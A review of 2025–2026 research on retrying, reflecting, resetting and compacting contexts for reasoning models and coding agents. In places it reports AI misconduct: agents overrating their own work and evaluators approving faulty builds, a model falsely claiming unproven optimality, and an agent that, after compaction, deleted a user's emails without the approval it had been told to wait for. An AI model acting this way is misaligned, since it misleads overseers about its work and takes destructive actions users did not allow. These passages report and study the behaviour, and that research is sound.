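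The success of self-repair also depended on the type of error. Across seven models, it fixed about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. A wrong answer shows that the program has a mistake but, unlike an undefined-name error, not what the mistake is.

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models, including some of the strongest of late 2026. The models had to write programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as deciding which warehouses to open. Each program had to use a prescribed method of splitting the problem into parts and produce a valid solution within 1% of the best possible one. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then checked that the code used the method and didn't label a solution optimal without proving it.

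The models failed on 119 of 972 first attempts. For each failure, Cheng and colleagues tried two kinds of retry. In regeneration, the model started a new session with only the original task. In reflection, the model first diagnosed the failure and wrote advice, and the next attempt received that advice along with the failed program.

| Total attempts allowed | Failures fixed by regeneration | Failures fixed by reflection |
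|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 94 |
| 3 | 83 | 110 |
| 10 | 110 | 117 |

Overall, 66% of reflection retries succeeded, compared with 39% of regeneration retries. These totals exaggerate the difference, because regeneration left more failures unfixed and so more of its retries were on hard cases. On the first retry, when both methods were applied to the same 119 failures, the rates were 79% and 56%. By the tenth attempt, reflection had solved only seven more cases than regeneration.

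Reflection worked best when the reviewer had named the defect. After GPT-6 Astra rejected a program's method, the next reflection attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When a solution was valid but not good enough, the model was told only that it had to improve, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures were of this second kind, and within three attempts it solved 75 problems with reflection and 76 without.

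Much of reflection's early lead came from one model repeating one mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 17 of the 27 extra cases that reflection had fixed after one retry. It often claimed that a solution was optimal without proving it, even though the original instructions warned against this. On one problem it made the same claim in all ten fresh attempts, but with reflection it fixed the mistake on the second attempt. If we count the unproven claims as acceptable, reflection's lead after one retry falls from 27 cases to 8.

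When a mistake is this persistent, one specific correction can help more than many restarts. But *DecompGym* doesn't show that the model needed to see its failed program, because the program and the advice always came together. It also reveals little about the best models, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never failed, and Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 fixed all nine of their combined failures on the first retry with either method.

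### When to show a reflection again

Reflection is less reliable when nobody identifies the error for the model. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to six attempts at small web-page tasks (MiniWoB) and purchases in a simulated online shop (WebShop). It compared blind retries with Reflexion, in which the model writes a reflection after each failure and reads all its reflections before trying again. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

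| Model | MiniWoB, blind | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, blind | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is too large to be chance, but Reflexion did slightly worse than blind retries for GLM on both sets. Two other ways of keeping notes on failures also helped in some cases and hurt in others. All three models are inexpensive and are not the strongest available.

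In a separate experiment with the older GPT-4o-mini, Bai and colleagues varied how often the agent saw its reflections. On 134 simulated household tasks, it solved 76.1% when it saw them before every retry, 74.6% when it never saw them, and 81.3% when the software hid them a quarter of the time. The agent that always saw them stopped improving after its third attempt. On 100 questions that required looking up facts, the agent that always saw its reflections led by a point or two early on but finished at 49%, compared with 50% for the agent that never saw them. The differences between these final scores could be due to chance, so the experiment suggests that showing reflections every time is not always best but doesn't establish that hiding them a quarter of the time is.

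An agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 household tasks that an agent that never saw them missed, and it missed 13 that the other solved. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent should alternate between using its reflections and exploring afresh. But two sets of attempts without reflections would also succeed on partly different tasks, so the difference alone is weak evidence.

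The reflections reduced exact repetition, unlike the failed programs in Verma's experiment. On the household tasks, the agent repeated its previous sequence of actions in about 11% of retries with reflections and 38% without them. This reduction fits Gumaan's finding that describing a failure does less harm than quoting it. None of the exact repeats succeeded, but most of the retries that did something different also failed.

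Bai and colleagues then asked the model to plan all its remaining attempts after each failure. In one case, the model had bought the wrong foundation product in the right colour. With five attempts left, it planned to keep the colour and use three attempts to find a different product and two to recheck the first one. Its next purchase succeeded. This method scored 1.6 to 17 points above blind retries in all six combinations of model and task set, although the two gains for GLM could be due to chance. Both methods had the same number of attempts, but the comparison did not count the extra computation for planning.

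### Which feedback is worth including

Advice can help a new attempt even if it was chosen for a different failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 252 programs that had failed to make a simulated robot arm lift or stack cubes. Within five blind retries, the model fixed 68.3% of them. It fixed 85.3% when each new prompt left out the failed program but included short instructions matched to the failure, such as to grasp an object before lifting it. Instructions chosen for a different failure on the same task worked just as well, at 86.1%. When the model was shown the failed program and had to edit it, it fixed only 21.4%, even with the matching instructions.

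The instructions seem to have helped by explaining the task, so they could have been in the first prompt. When Aphale and Singh put them there and also reworded the request, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. The standard instruction to grasp the centre was wrong for a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, and it lowered the success rate from 97.5% with blind retries to 82.5%.

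Failed attempts may be more informative in real software, where a model has to explore unfamiliar code. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, had GPT-5.4-mini retry 181 failed repairs of real Python bugs. The retries passed the relevant tests 29.8% of the time when the model saw nothing from the failed attempt, 39.2% when it saw a shortened transcript of that attempt, and 37.2% when it saw a lesson it had written from that transcript. Neither gain was statistically clear. The gains were similar and equally uncertain with the larger GPT-5.4.

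The transcript may have helped mainly by getting the agent to act. Blind retries ended without editing any code 31% of the time, compared with 14% for retries that saw the transcript. Telling the agent only that its last attempt had failed made no clear difference.

Some repairs that passed the relevant tests broke other tests. This happened in 11 of 71 such repairs when the agent had seen the transcript, compared with 3 of 67 when it had seen only the lesson and 3 of 54 when it had retried blind. Ye and colleagues suggest that agents that see how a program failed a test may aim too narrowly at passing that test. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to run a wider set of tests on any repair guided by test results.

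The extra success must also justify the cost of the feedback. A blind retry in this study cost about 2.1 cents, a retry with the transcript 2.5 cents, and a retry with a lesson 3.0 cents. Dividing these costs by the success rates gives about 7.0, 6.4 and 8.1 cents per repaired bug. A retry with a lesson therefore cost slightly more per repaired bug than a blind retry, though these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the success rates.

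More failures do not necessarily provide more information. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) showed a model 37 different failed patches in a clean workspace and found no evidence of improvement. Long summaries can also anchor new attempts to the old reasoning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, so they left the summaries out and offered the agent only its earlier code edits, which it could ignore.

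The software should give a new attempt a short description of a specific error in the failed one, preferably an error that a test or reviewer has confirmed. With small models, it should leave out the failed program unless part of it is worth keeping. For the strongest models, there is too little evidence to say whether showing the failed program does harm. If the only information available is that an attempt failed, a blind restart with random sampling is usually the better first choice. If several fresh attempts fail in the same way, the model will probably keep making the same mistake, and it is worth using a reviewer that can identify it.

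## What must be carried over when the context is cleared?

A failed attempt may leave nothing useful except a description of its error. An attempt that fills its context without failing usually contains partial results, which the model would need thousands of tokens to work out again. A reset discards these results unless the text carried over includes them. The simplest option is to carry over the end of the reasoning.

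### Keeping only the latest reasoning

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, do this with a method called Delethink. The model first reasons for up to 8,192 tokens in the normal way. If it hasn't finished, the software clears the context and builds a new one from the question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,096 tokens. The model then writes up to 4,096 more tokens before the next reset. With chunks of $C$ tokens, a carried tail of $m$ tokens and at most $I$ chunks, the model can write a total of

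$$C + (I-1)(C-m)$$

tokens. Five chunks allow 24,576 tokens of reasoning, although the context never holds much more than 8,192 tokens and the question.

Suppose the model derives a formula around its 2,000th token and needs it around its 9,000th. The first reset deletes the formula unless the model wrote it out again between tokens 4,097 and 8,192. Aghajohari and colleagues use reinforcement learning to encourage this repetition. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training makes every chunk of the successful attempts more likely. Attempts that lose a needed formula tend to fail, so training favours those that keep what they need in the tail, even though nobody tells the model what to repeat.

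They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model in this way and compared it with the same model trained to write a single chain of up to 24,576 tokens. Delethink scored higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another school mathematics contest, and about the same or slightly higher on science and programming questions. It also scored 5.5 points higher than a model trained on single chains of 8,192 tokens, so the later chunks contributed to its score.

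Models could do much of this before any training. With chunks of about 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B came close to their ordinary accuracy. On GPQA, using majority voting, GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 questions with resets and 159 without. The small R1 models did about as well with a tail of 1,000 tokens as with one of 7,000, which suggests that their reasoning already repeats most of the information needed to continue. Qwen3-30B, however, needed a long tail on maths and programming problems.

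Clearing the context also affects when a model stops. Aghajohari and colleagues took the model they had trained on single long chains and ran it in chunks, with no further training. Its accuracy rose by nearly 4 points as it reasoned past its usual limit. They attribute this to the model behaving as if it still has room to continue when its context holds fewer than 8,000 tokens, and the effect vanished when they allowed contexts of up to 16,000 tokens. Part of the benefit of a reset may therefore come from longer reasoning rather than better reasoning. The same tendency can also do harm, as when the R1 models, run in chunks of only 2,000 tokens, almost never finished within their budget.

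### More reading, less attention

Delethink rereads the carried tail after every reset, so it processes more tokens than it writes, but each token attends to a much shorter context. The table compares the two, ignoring the question and the 100 opening tokens.

| Tokens written | Method | Tokens processed | Pairwise attention comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | One chain | 24,576 | 302 million |
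| 24,576 | Delethink | 40,960 | 168 million |
| 98,304 | One chain | 98,304 | 4,832 million |
| 98,304 | Delethink | 188,416 | 772 million |

At the shorter length, Delethink saves less computation on attention than it adds through extra reading. Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that it takes slightly more arithmetic than a single chain up to about 30,000 tokens and less after that. Delethink can still be faster below that point, because shorter contexts take up less memory and each chip can work on more attempts at once. A training step with a 24,576-token limit took 215 seconds with Delethink and 248.5 seconds with single chains.

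The savings are much larger for long reasoning. For attempts averaging over 90,000 tokens, training would take an estimated 7 months on one Nvidia H100 chip with Delethink, compared with 27 months with single chains. A Delethink model with a limit of about 98,000 tokens reached 49% on AIME 2024 after only 150 training steps. The researchers could not afford to train a single-chain model at that length, so they have no accuracy comparison where Delethink saves the most.

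### Learning to write a summary

Carrying over only the tail of the reasoning keeps recent text whether or not it matters, and drops an important early result unless the model happens to repeat it. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a summary instead. After up to about 6,000 tokens of reasoning, the model summarises its progress, and the next round starts with only the question and that summary. In the last round, the model writes an answer rather than a summary.

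Training has two stages. The model first learns the format from ordinary reasoning chains that the researchers cut into pieces, with summaries by another small model. Reinforcement learning then rewards whole attempts for a right final answer, and every round of an attempt shares the reward, so a good first summary gets credit for a success several rounds later. In one version, the reward for a right answer also depends on the number of rounds, $n$:

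$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{5}\right)^2.$$

A right answer gets a reward of 1 in the first round, 0.84 in the third and 0.36 in the fifth, while a wrong answer always gets 0. The penalty for later rounds is deliberately mild at first. When Yan and colleagues tried a linear penalty, accuracy collapsed late in training, apparently because the model stopped before it had reasoned enough.

The next table gives averages over MATH problems, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, for models after reinforcement learning.

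| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 1.5 billion parameters | One chain | 47.3% | 14,450 | 149 |
| R1, 1.5 billion parameters | Summaries | 54.0% | 20,020 | 100 |
| R1, 1.5 billion parameters | Summaries, fewer rounds rewarded | 50.6% | 10,660 | 48 |
| Qwen3-4B | One chain | 57.1% | 13,630 | 535 |
| Qwen3-4B | Summaries | 58.7% | 15,690 | 265 |
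| Qwen3-4B | Summaries, fewer rounds rewarded | 56.7% | 10,320 | 155 |

The smaller model used 39% more tokens than the single chain to reach 54.0%, so comparing their scores is not fair. The version that rewards fewer rounds is better evidence, since it beat the single chain by 3.3 points with 26% fewer tokens. The stronger Qwen model gained much less. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points when it used more tokens and fell by half a point when it used fewer, so for that model summaries mainly saved time.

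Yan and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned to write good summaries. Before reinforcement learning, replacing its summaries with those of the other small model raised its AIME 2024 score from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, the same replacement lowered the score from 50.9% to 48.4%, so the model's own summaries had become more useful to it than the other model's. It had also learned when to summarise, as forcing it to do so after a fixed 5,000 tokens lowered its score by 2.5 points.

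Yan and colleagues also gave the trained model's summaries to the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, which had not been trained to continue from a summary. It did clearly worse than the trained model, and summaries from later rounds helped it solve hardly any more problems. They conclude that models have to learn how to continue from a summary. That seems plausible, but the ordinary model also lacked the reinforcement learning that had made the trained model better at maths. A fairer test would give the summaries to a model with equally good maths training on single chains.

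They describe the ideal summary with a formula from information theory. Let $Q$ be the question, $R$ the reasoning so far, $S$ the summary, and $A$ whether the final answer turns out right. The best summary minimises

$$I(S;R\mid Q) - \beta\, I(S;A\mid Q),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another and $\beta$ sets the balance. The first term favours short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning, and the second favours keeping whatever bears on success. Copying another model's summaries doesn't optimise the second term, because the copied summaries don't depend on whether the answer was right. The formula has a flaw, however. A summary that dooms an attempt reveals as much about $A$ as one that saves it. The reward that Yan and colleagues actually use avoids this problem because it pays only for right answers.

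Their summaries also beat Delethink's raw tails throughout training on both AIME sets, with the same starting model, problems and training settings. But their model had the extra stage of learning from examples, and it averaged 23,360 tokens on AIME 2024, close to the most that Delethink could write in training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that summaries are better than tails when training and token use are equal. They also acknowledge that a raw tail has an advantage because it can't misstate the reasoning it copies.

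### Passing working files to a fresh call

Some tasks produce too many details to fit in a short summary or a tail. To find the most common type of event in a long transcript, for example, a model needs a list of every event it has found. Mitra and Ulukus (2026) let the model keep such lists in files in *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning*. Each call to the model starts with a fresh context, the original question and documents, and tools for running code. It also receives a summary of earlier work, a page of notes called a blackboard, and any files from previous calls. The notes contain the current best answer, verified facts, assumptions and open questions. If a call can't yet support an answer, it must specify one concrete step for the next call to take.

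In the transcript example, the first call would list the candidate events in a file, the second would check and correct the list, and the third would count the events and answer. The software saves the full record of every call, but a later call reads it only if the notes and files are not enough. The reset therefore loses less information than in the other two methods, because a later call can look up what the notes left out. Coding agents use handoff files in much the same way, as the next section describes.

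Mitra and Ulukus tested GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025, on four sets of questions about long texts. No model in this experiment had special training.

| Question set | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, chain of calls | Cost per question, one call | Cost per question, chain of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 87% | 92% | $0.11 | $0.21 |
| BABILong | 44% | 59% | $0.13 | $0.32 |
| LongBench v2 | 41% | 52% | $0.12 | $0.29 |
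| OOLONG-real | 14% | 38% | $0.14 | $0.44 |

The chain was more accurate on every set, but it cost two and a half times as much on average ($0.315 against $0.125), and the paper reports no comparison at equal computation. We can make a rough one for OOLONG-real, where the model has to combine many small observations. Three separate calls would cost about $0.42. If they succeed independently and 14% of the time on average, at least one would be right on at most 36% of the questions. The chain reached 38% without a verifier, so its gain probably came from more than extra attempts. On BABILong, two separate calls cost less than the chain and could include a right answer up to 69% of the time, so choosing between them with a good verifier might beat the chain's 59%.

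It is less clear that the fresh contexts caused the gains. The paper describes the single call as direct prediction in one place and as using tools in another, so some of the gain may come from running code. The paper also doesn't test one long session that keeps the same notes and files without resets.

Files can also preserve mistakes. Later calls are instructed to keep the structure of existing files and correct the contents. Mitra and Ulukus warn that if the first call defines an "event" badly, later calls may fill in a list built on the wrong definition. A later call may also ignore a good file and start again from a worse position.

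### Checking a result before keeping it

None of these methods guarantees that the carried text is correct. The earlier reliability bound from Liu and colleagues covers a model that retries each of $N$ steps until a result passes a check or the tries run out. The bound depends on $\rho$, the share of results that the check rejects, and $a$, the share of accepted results that are wrong.

In their example of 100 steps, the check rejects half of all results, and 0.02% of those it accepts are wrong. All 12 tries allowed at a step fail with probability $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.024%. Each step therefore gives a correct result at least 99.956% of the time, and all 100 do so at least 95.7% of the time. The software has to allow for up to 1,200 tries, but a step takes just under two on average when half of them pass, so the whole task takes fewer than 200 on average.

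Extra tries don't reduce $a$, because every try has the same chances of passing a right or a wrong result. Suppose that on each try, the check rejects the result half the time, accepts a right result 49.5% of the time and accepts a wrong one 0.5% of the time. One accepted result in 100 is wrong. A second try happens only if the check rejected the first, and it has the same three probabilities, so one in 100 of the results accepted on the second try is also wrong. The same is true of the twelfth. In general, if $w$ is the chance of accepting a wrong result on one try, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

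$$a = \frac{w}{1-\rho},$$

and the number of tries doesn't appear in it.

To guarantee a chance of failure no greater than $\delta$, even with as many tries as necessary, the check needs

$$a < 1-(1-\delta)^{1/N}.$$

For 95% reliability over 100 steps, at most about one accepted result in 1,950 can be wrong. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is about one in 19,500. These limits assume that a wrong result is never repaired, so a system that can find and repair earlier mistakes could use a weaker check.

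A stricter check can lower $a$, but it may also reject more correct results. Suppose each of 20 checks makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of the others. If all 20 must accept a result, only 12% of correct results pass. If a majority is enough, nearly all correct results pass, and fewer than one in a million wrong results do. But checks by the same language model are unlikely to be independent. If the checker is prone to the same error as the model that produced the result, all 20 checks may make the same wrong decision.

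The check must also cover everything the software carries forward. Confirming a numerical answer doesn't confirm the reasoning beside it, and the next step may use a false statement from that reasoning. A correct answer may also lack an assumption that the next step needs. In the earlier equation example, "$x=\pm 2$" is correct if $x$ isn't zero, but it is wrong if the note leaves out that condition.

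Liu and colleagues' experiments do not directly test these guarantees. The researchers gave models 250 pairs of maths problems and carried over whole answers to the first problem, without checking individual steps. The software could keep several answers, and it continued even when none met the selection rule. On average, four R1 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters solved the second problem 36.2% of the time with nothing carried over, 57.2% with the first answer and 58.3% with both the answer and its reasoning.

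These figures are weak evidence that a short answer is almost as useful as the full reasoning, because the second problem never depended on the first and the models didn't need the carried answer. The prompts also gave different instructions, which may explain much of the 21-point gain. A better test would use problems in which later steps depend on earlier results, and would count an attempt as successful only if every part was right.

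### What a short note loses

A short note can leave out an old mistake, but it can leave out a needed fact just as easily. Suppose a context contains ten facts that the model still needs and one harmful error, and the note keeps each of the eleven items with the same probability $k$. The chance that it keeps all ten facts and drops the error is

$$k^{10}(1-k),$$

which is never more than about 3.5%. Making the note longer or shorter can't fix this. If the note instead keeps each needed fact 99% of the time and the error only 20% of the time, the chance rises to 72%. What matters is how well the writer of the note can tell facts from errors, and summaries in ordinary prose often blur the difference. Yan and colleagues point out that such summaries have no explicit way to mark the logical status of a statement, so the next round has to work out again which statements are established and which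 are guesses.

Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords to test for the loss of needed facts. A solver has to remember every word already in the grid, and Delethink deletes those words unless the model writes them out again. On 7×7 grids, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B did about as well with resets as without. On 14×14 grids, where there is far more to remember, they did worse with resets. Neither model had been trained with Delethink. Training might teach them to copy out the grid before each reset, but a large enough grid would not fit in the tail.

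Another option is to delete selected passages and keep the rest word for word. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Free()*, trained a small add-on that does this after every 5,000 tokens of reasoning. It marks the start and end of each passage it classifies as useless, and the software deletes those passages. On six sets of hard problems, mostly maths, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 44.2% to 48.1% with 21% fewer tokens. Qwen3-235B gained only 1.3 points but used 26% fewer tokens.

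Choosing what to delete was difficult even for a much larger model. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the deletions for Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose only to 45.6%. Gemini often removed useful clues that Qwen then had to work out again. To train the add-on, they tested each proposed deletion by running eight continuations with the passage and eight without it, and kept only the deletions that didn't lower accuracy. This directly measures whether the model still needs a passage, but eight continuations are too few to be reliable. A deletion that lowered the true success rate from 50% to 40% would still pass about 44% of the time.

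Their most striking result is for questions on which Qwen3-235B reasoned for more than 80,000 tokens without deletions. It got none of these right that way and about half with deletions. But the researchers chose these questions because the ordinary attempts were so long, and a fresh attempt might also have solved some of them. As with restarts from failed chains, a fair comparison would include new attempts at the same questions.

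Omitting a fact from the note and carrying over an error do different amounts of harm. A model can derive a missing formula again or reread a document that the software has kept, though this uses more tokens. It can't recover a user's stated preference or the result of an experiment if no other record exists. An error in the note may do more harm than either kind of loss, because nothing in the next session prompts the model to look for it.

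## Do agents on long tasks work better with clean contexts?

A model solving a maths problem has only its context to work with, so a reset destroys whatever the note leaves out. An agent also works on things outside its context. When the software clears a coding agent's context, the program the agent was writing stays on disk, and in the next session the agent can read it, run it and see which parts work.

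Mistakes also remain after the context is cleared, as they did when models edited documents in a series of fresh sessions. To restart a coding task from scratch, the software has to restore the original files as well as clear the context, and it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

### A reset in a coding agent

In a 2026 account of its harnesses (the software around a model that runs its tools and manages its context), Anthropic describes a way to build programs over many sessions. One agent splits the specification into a task list. A coding agent then builds one feature at a time and leaves files for the next session.

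Suppose an agent is building a booking website. In the first session, it writes a list of 40 features, marks them all unfinished, and sets up git, which stores successive versions of the code. In the second session, it builds and tests the login page, saves the code in git, ticks the feature off, and adds a line to a progress file: "Login works, password reset still to do." The harness then closes the session. The third session starts with an empty context and an instruction to read the feature list, the progress file and the recent git history. The agent runs the existing tests, in case the last session broke something, and picks the next feature.

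If the third session breaks the booking calendar, and something detects the problem, the harness can return to the state saved after the login page and start a fourth session. This is a partial restart from a clear point, which a chain of thought doesn't have.

### Winding up early

Anthropic gives two reasons for resetting the context. Models tend to lose coherence as the context fills, and some start wrapping up their work too early as they approach their perceived context limit. Anthropic calls the second problem "context anxiety". It was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Starting a fresh session eliminated it, which compaction had not done, but resets also used more tokens, added delays and made the harness more complicated.

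Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped winding down early. Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour had disappeared even in the old harness, which suggests that the new model caused the change. This is engineering experience, not a controlled trial, and Anthropic gives no success rates with and without resets for either model.

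There is little other evidence on early wind-down. *Lost in Context* (2026) reports that when models voiced this kind of worry while solving puzzles, their reasoning was shorter and less accurate. But a model may voice it because the puzzle is already going badly. The chunked-reasoning experiment by Aghajohari and colleagues gives more direct evidence, since their model reasoned for longer when the software kept its context short.

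Agents can also stall while they still have context space. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents left to run for tens of hours became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops despite compaction. Hourly context resets helped. Five minutes before each reset, the harness prompted the agent to update its memory files while its recent work was still in context.

### Agents that overrate their own work

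A progress file partly records the agent's judgement of its own work, and Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person would find it mediocre. Anthropic therefore added a second agent as an evaluator, which clicks through the running application and grades it against criteria the two agents agree on before coding starts. For one level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria.

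The evaluator was lenient too. Early versions found real faults in the work, then reasoned their way to approving it anyway. Fixing this took several rounds of prompt changes, but Anthropic found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

In one comparison, Opus 4.5 was asked to build a program for making video games. Working alone, it produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable one, at more than 20 times the cost. The harness included a planner that expanded the request into 16 features, so the improvement can't be credited to the evaluator alone. After moving to Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran the evaluator only at the end of a build, and judged it unnecessary for tasks the model already did reliably.

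Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, offer more controlled evidence that agents check their work too little. They asked agents to rebuild existing programs, which the agents could run for comparison, and scored the results with hidden tests. In all 17 GPT-5.6 Sol runs they read by hand, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On 16 hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 56.4% of the hidden tests. Adding one sentence that told it to probe the original program first raised the average by 6.7 points, though the median gain was only 1.3 points. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 73.5% without the sentence and did slightly worse with it.

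### Hiding old tool outputs

Resets and summaries both discard the agent's own account of its work. A simpler option is to discard only the tool outputs, such as file contents and test logs. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that these outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in a coding agent's average turn.

The study compared three ways of handling an agent's history on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The first kept everything. The second replaced outputs more than ten turns old with a short placeholder but kept all the agent's reasoning and actions. In the third, a model summarised 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten intact. The table gives the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

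| Model | Everything kept | Old outputs hidden | Old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

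Hiding old outputs roughly halved the cost for four of the five configurations, and summaries were usually no better. For Gemini with thinking, the solve rate fell by 4 points with hidden outputs and 9 with summaries. Both losses were statistically significant, which contradicts Lindenbauer and colleagues' own conclusion that neither method significantly lowers the solve rate. Hiding outputs still lowered Gemini's cost per solved issue to about $0.66, compared with $1.39 when the agent kept everything.

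Qwen3-Coder took 15% more turns with summaries than with its full history, perhaps because summaries obscure the signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the cost.

The experiment shows that coding agents can do without most old tool output. It doesn't test a clean context, because the agent's earlier reasoning stayed in view or was summarized. The best settings also depended on the harness. In a second harness, OpenHands, hiding outputs after ten turns lowered performance drastically, and the method matched summaries only after the researchers retuned it. All the models date from 2025.

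### Fresh sessions against continuous ones

When an agent has many hours for a task, restarting it without its files or its earlier context is usually a poor use of the time. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, scored 36.1.

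Full restarts can still do better than one long session if each attempt is long enough. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that wrote programs to control simulated robots, comparing one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long. On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol typically had its first success after 21 minutes and Gemini 3.6 Flash after 36. For these two models, the best of three 40-minute sessions beat one two-hour session by 1.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. The other three models needed about an hour or longer, and they scored 5 to 24 points lower when their time was split. This is consistent with restart theory, since a cutoff before the first success wastes the whole attempt.

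Lyu and colleagues tested whether it helps to clear an agent's context but keep its files, using GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol on three hard tasks. They let an agent work for 8 to 12 hours, until its score was rising only slowly, and then had two agents continue from its code. One resumed the same session, with automatic compaction. The other worked in a series of fresh sessions, with its context cleared every three hours.

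The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, this would happen by chance about one time in 64. By the end, the two methods were close in five of the six comparisons. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol rebuilding delta, a program that displays differences between files. The resumed session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it passed the same tests as before. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, checked a wide range of features, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

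A clean context helped an agent that was stuck on one part of the job, but it rarely changed the final result. The tasks were few and hand-picked, and every comparison began after progress had slowed. A session still improving might lose more from a reset.

Some evidence also suggests that agents benefit from a longer history. *EdgeBench* ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context of either 200,000 or one million tokens and the same files available in both cases. With the longer context, the model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Files and summaries did not fully replace the history dropped from the shorter context.

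Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, seem to disagree. They triggered compaction at points from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. But they ran only a few tasks, twice each, too few to detect a five-point difference reliably, and they tested nothing close to a million tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did do worse with early compaction. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, it scored about 0.60 when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later and 0.38 at 160,000.

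Some models' scores depended on which model wrote the summaries. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote them, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's hardly changed. Letting the agent consult a file of its full history did not clearly improve any model's score over ordinary summaries.

### Decisions and instructions that summaries drop

Benchmark scores can miss some of the harm from compaction. In one coding session, an agent had worked out how to clean up text that a user copied from a terminal program by intercepting the program's own copy function. After the first compaction, the agent told the user that this was impossible and built a workaround.

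Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, replayed this session from just before the compaction, using the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. Without compaction, the agent carried out its plan in 15 of 15 runs. With the harness's default summary, it did so in 13 of 35. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the summariser did not receive. Their own method, which keeps every user message and all the agent's visible text word for word and lets the agent search the full record, preserved the plan in 24 of 35 runs.

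Woolford and Suzuki repeated the test with GPT-6.1 Terra. It kept the plan in none of 20 runs with the default summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of their method that could not recover the old reasoning. All of Terra's summaries described a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy function. This shows that a newer model can still lose a decision. They chose this session because compaction had already derailed it, so these rates don't show how often such failures happen.

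Compaction can also drop a user's instructions, which can be more dangerous than losing a plan. After reports that an agent had deleted a user's emails, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

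Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Deletions followed 8% of those summaries and 37% of the others. Repeating the instruction right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In the example the researchers print, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which repeating the instruction would not correct.

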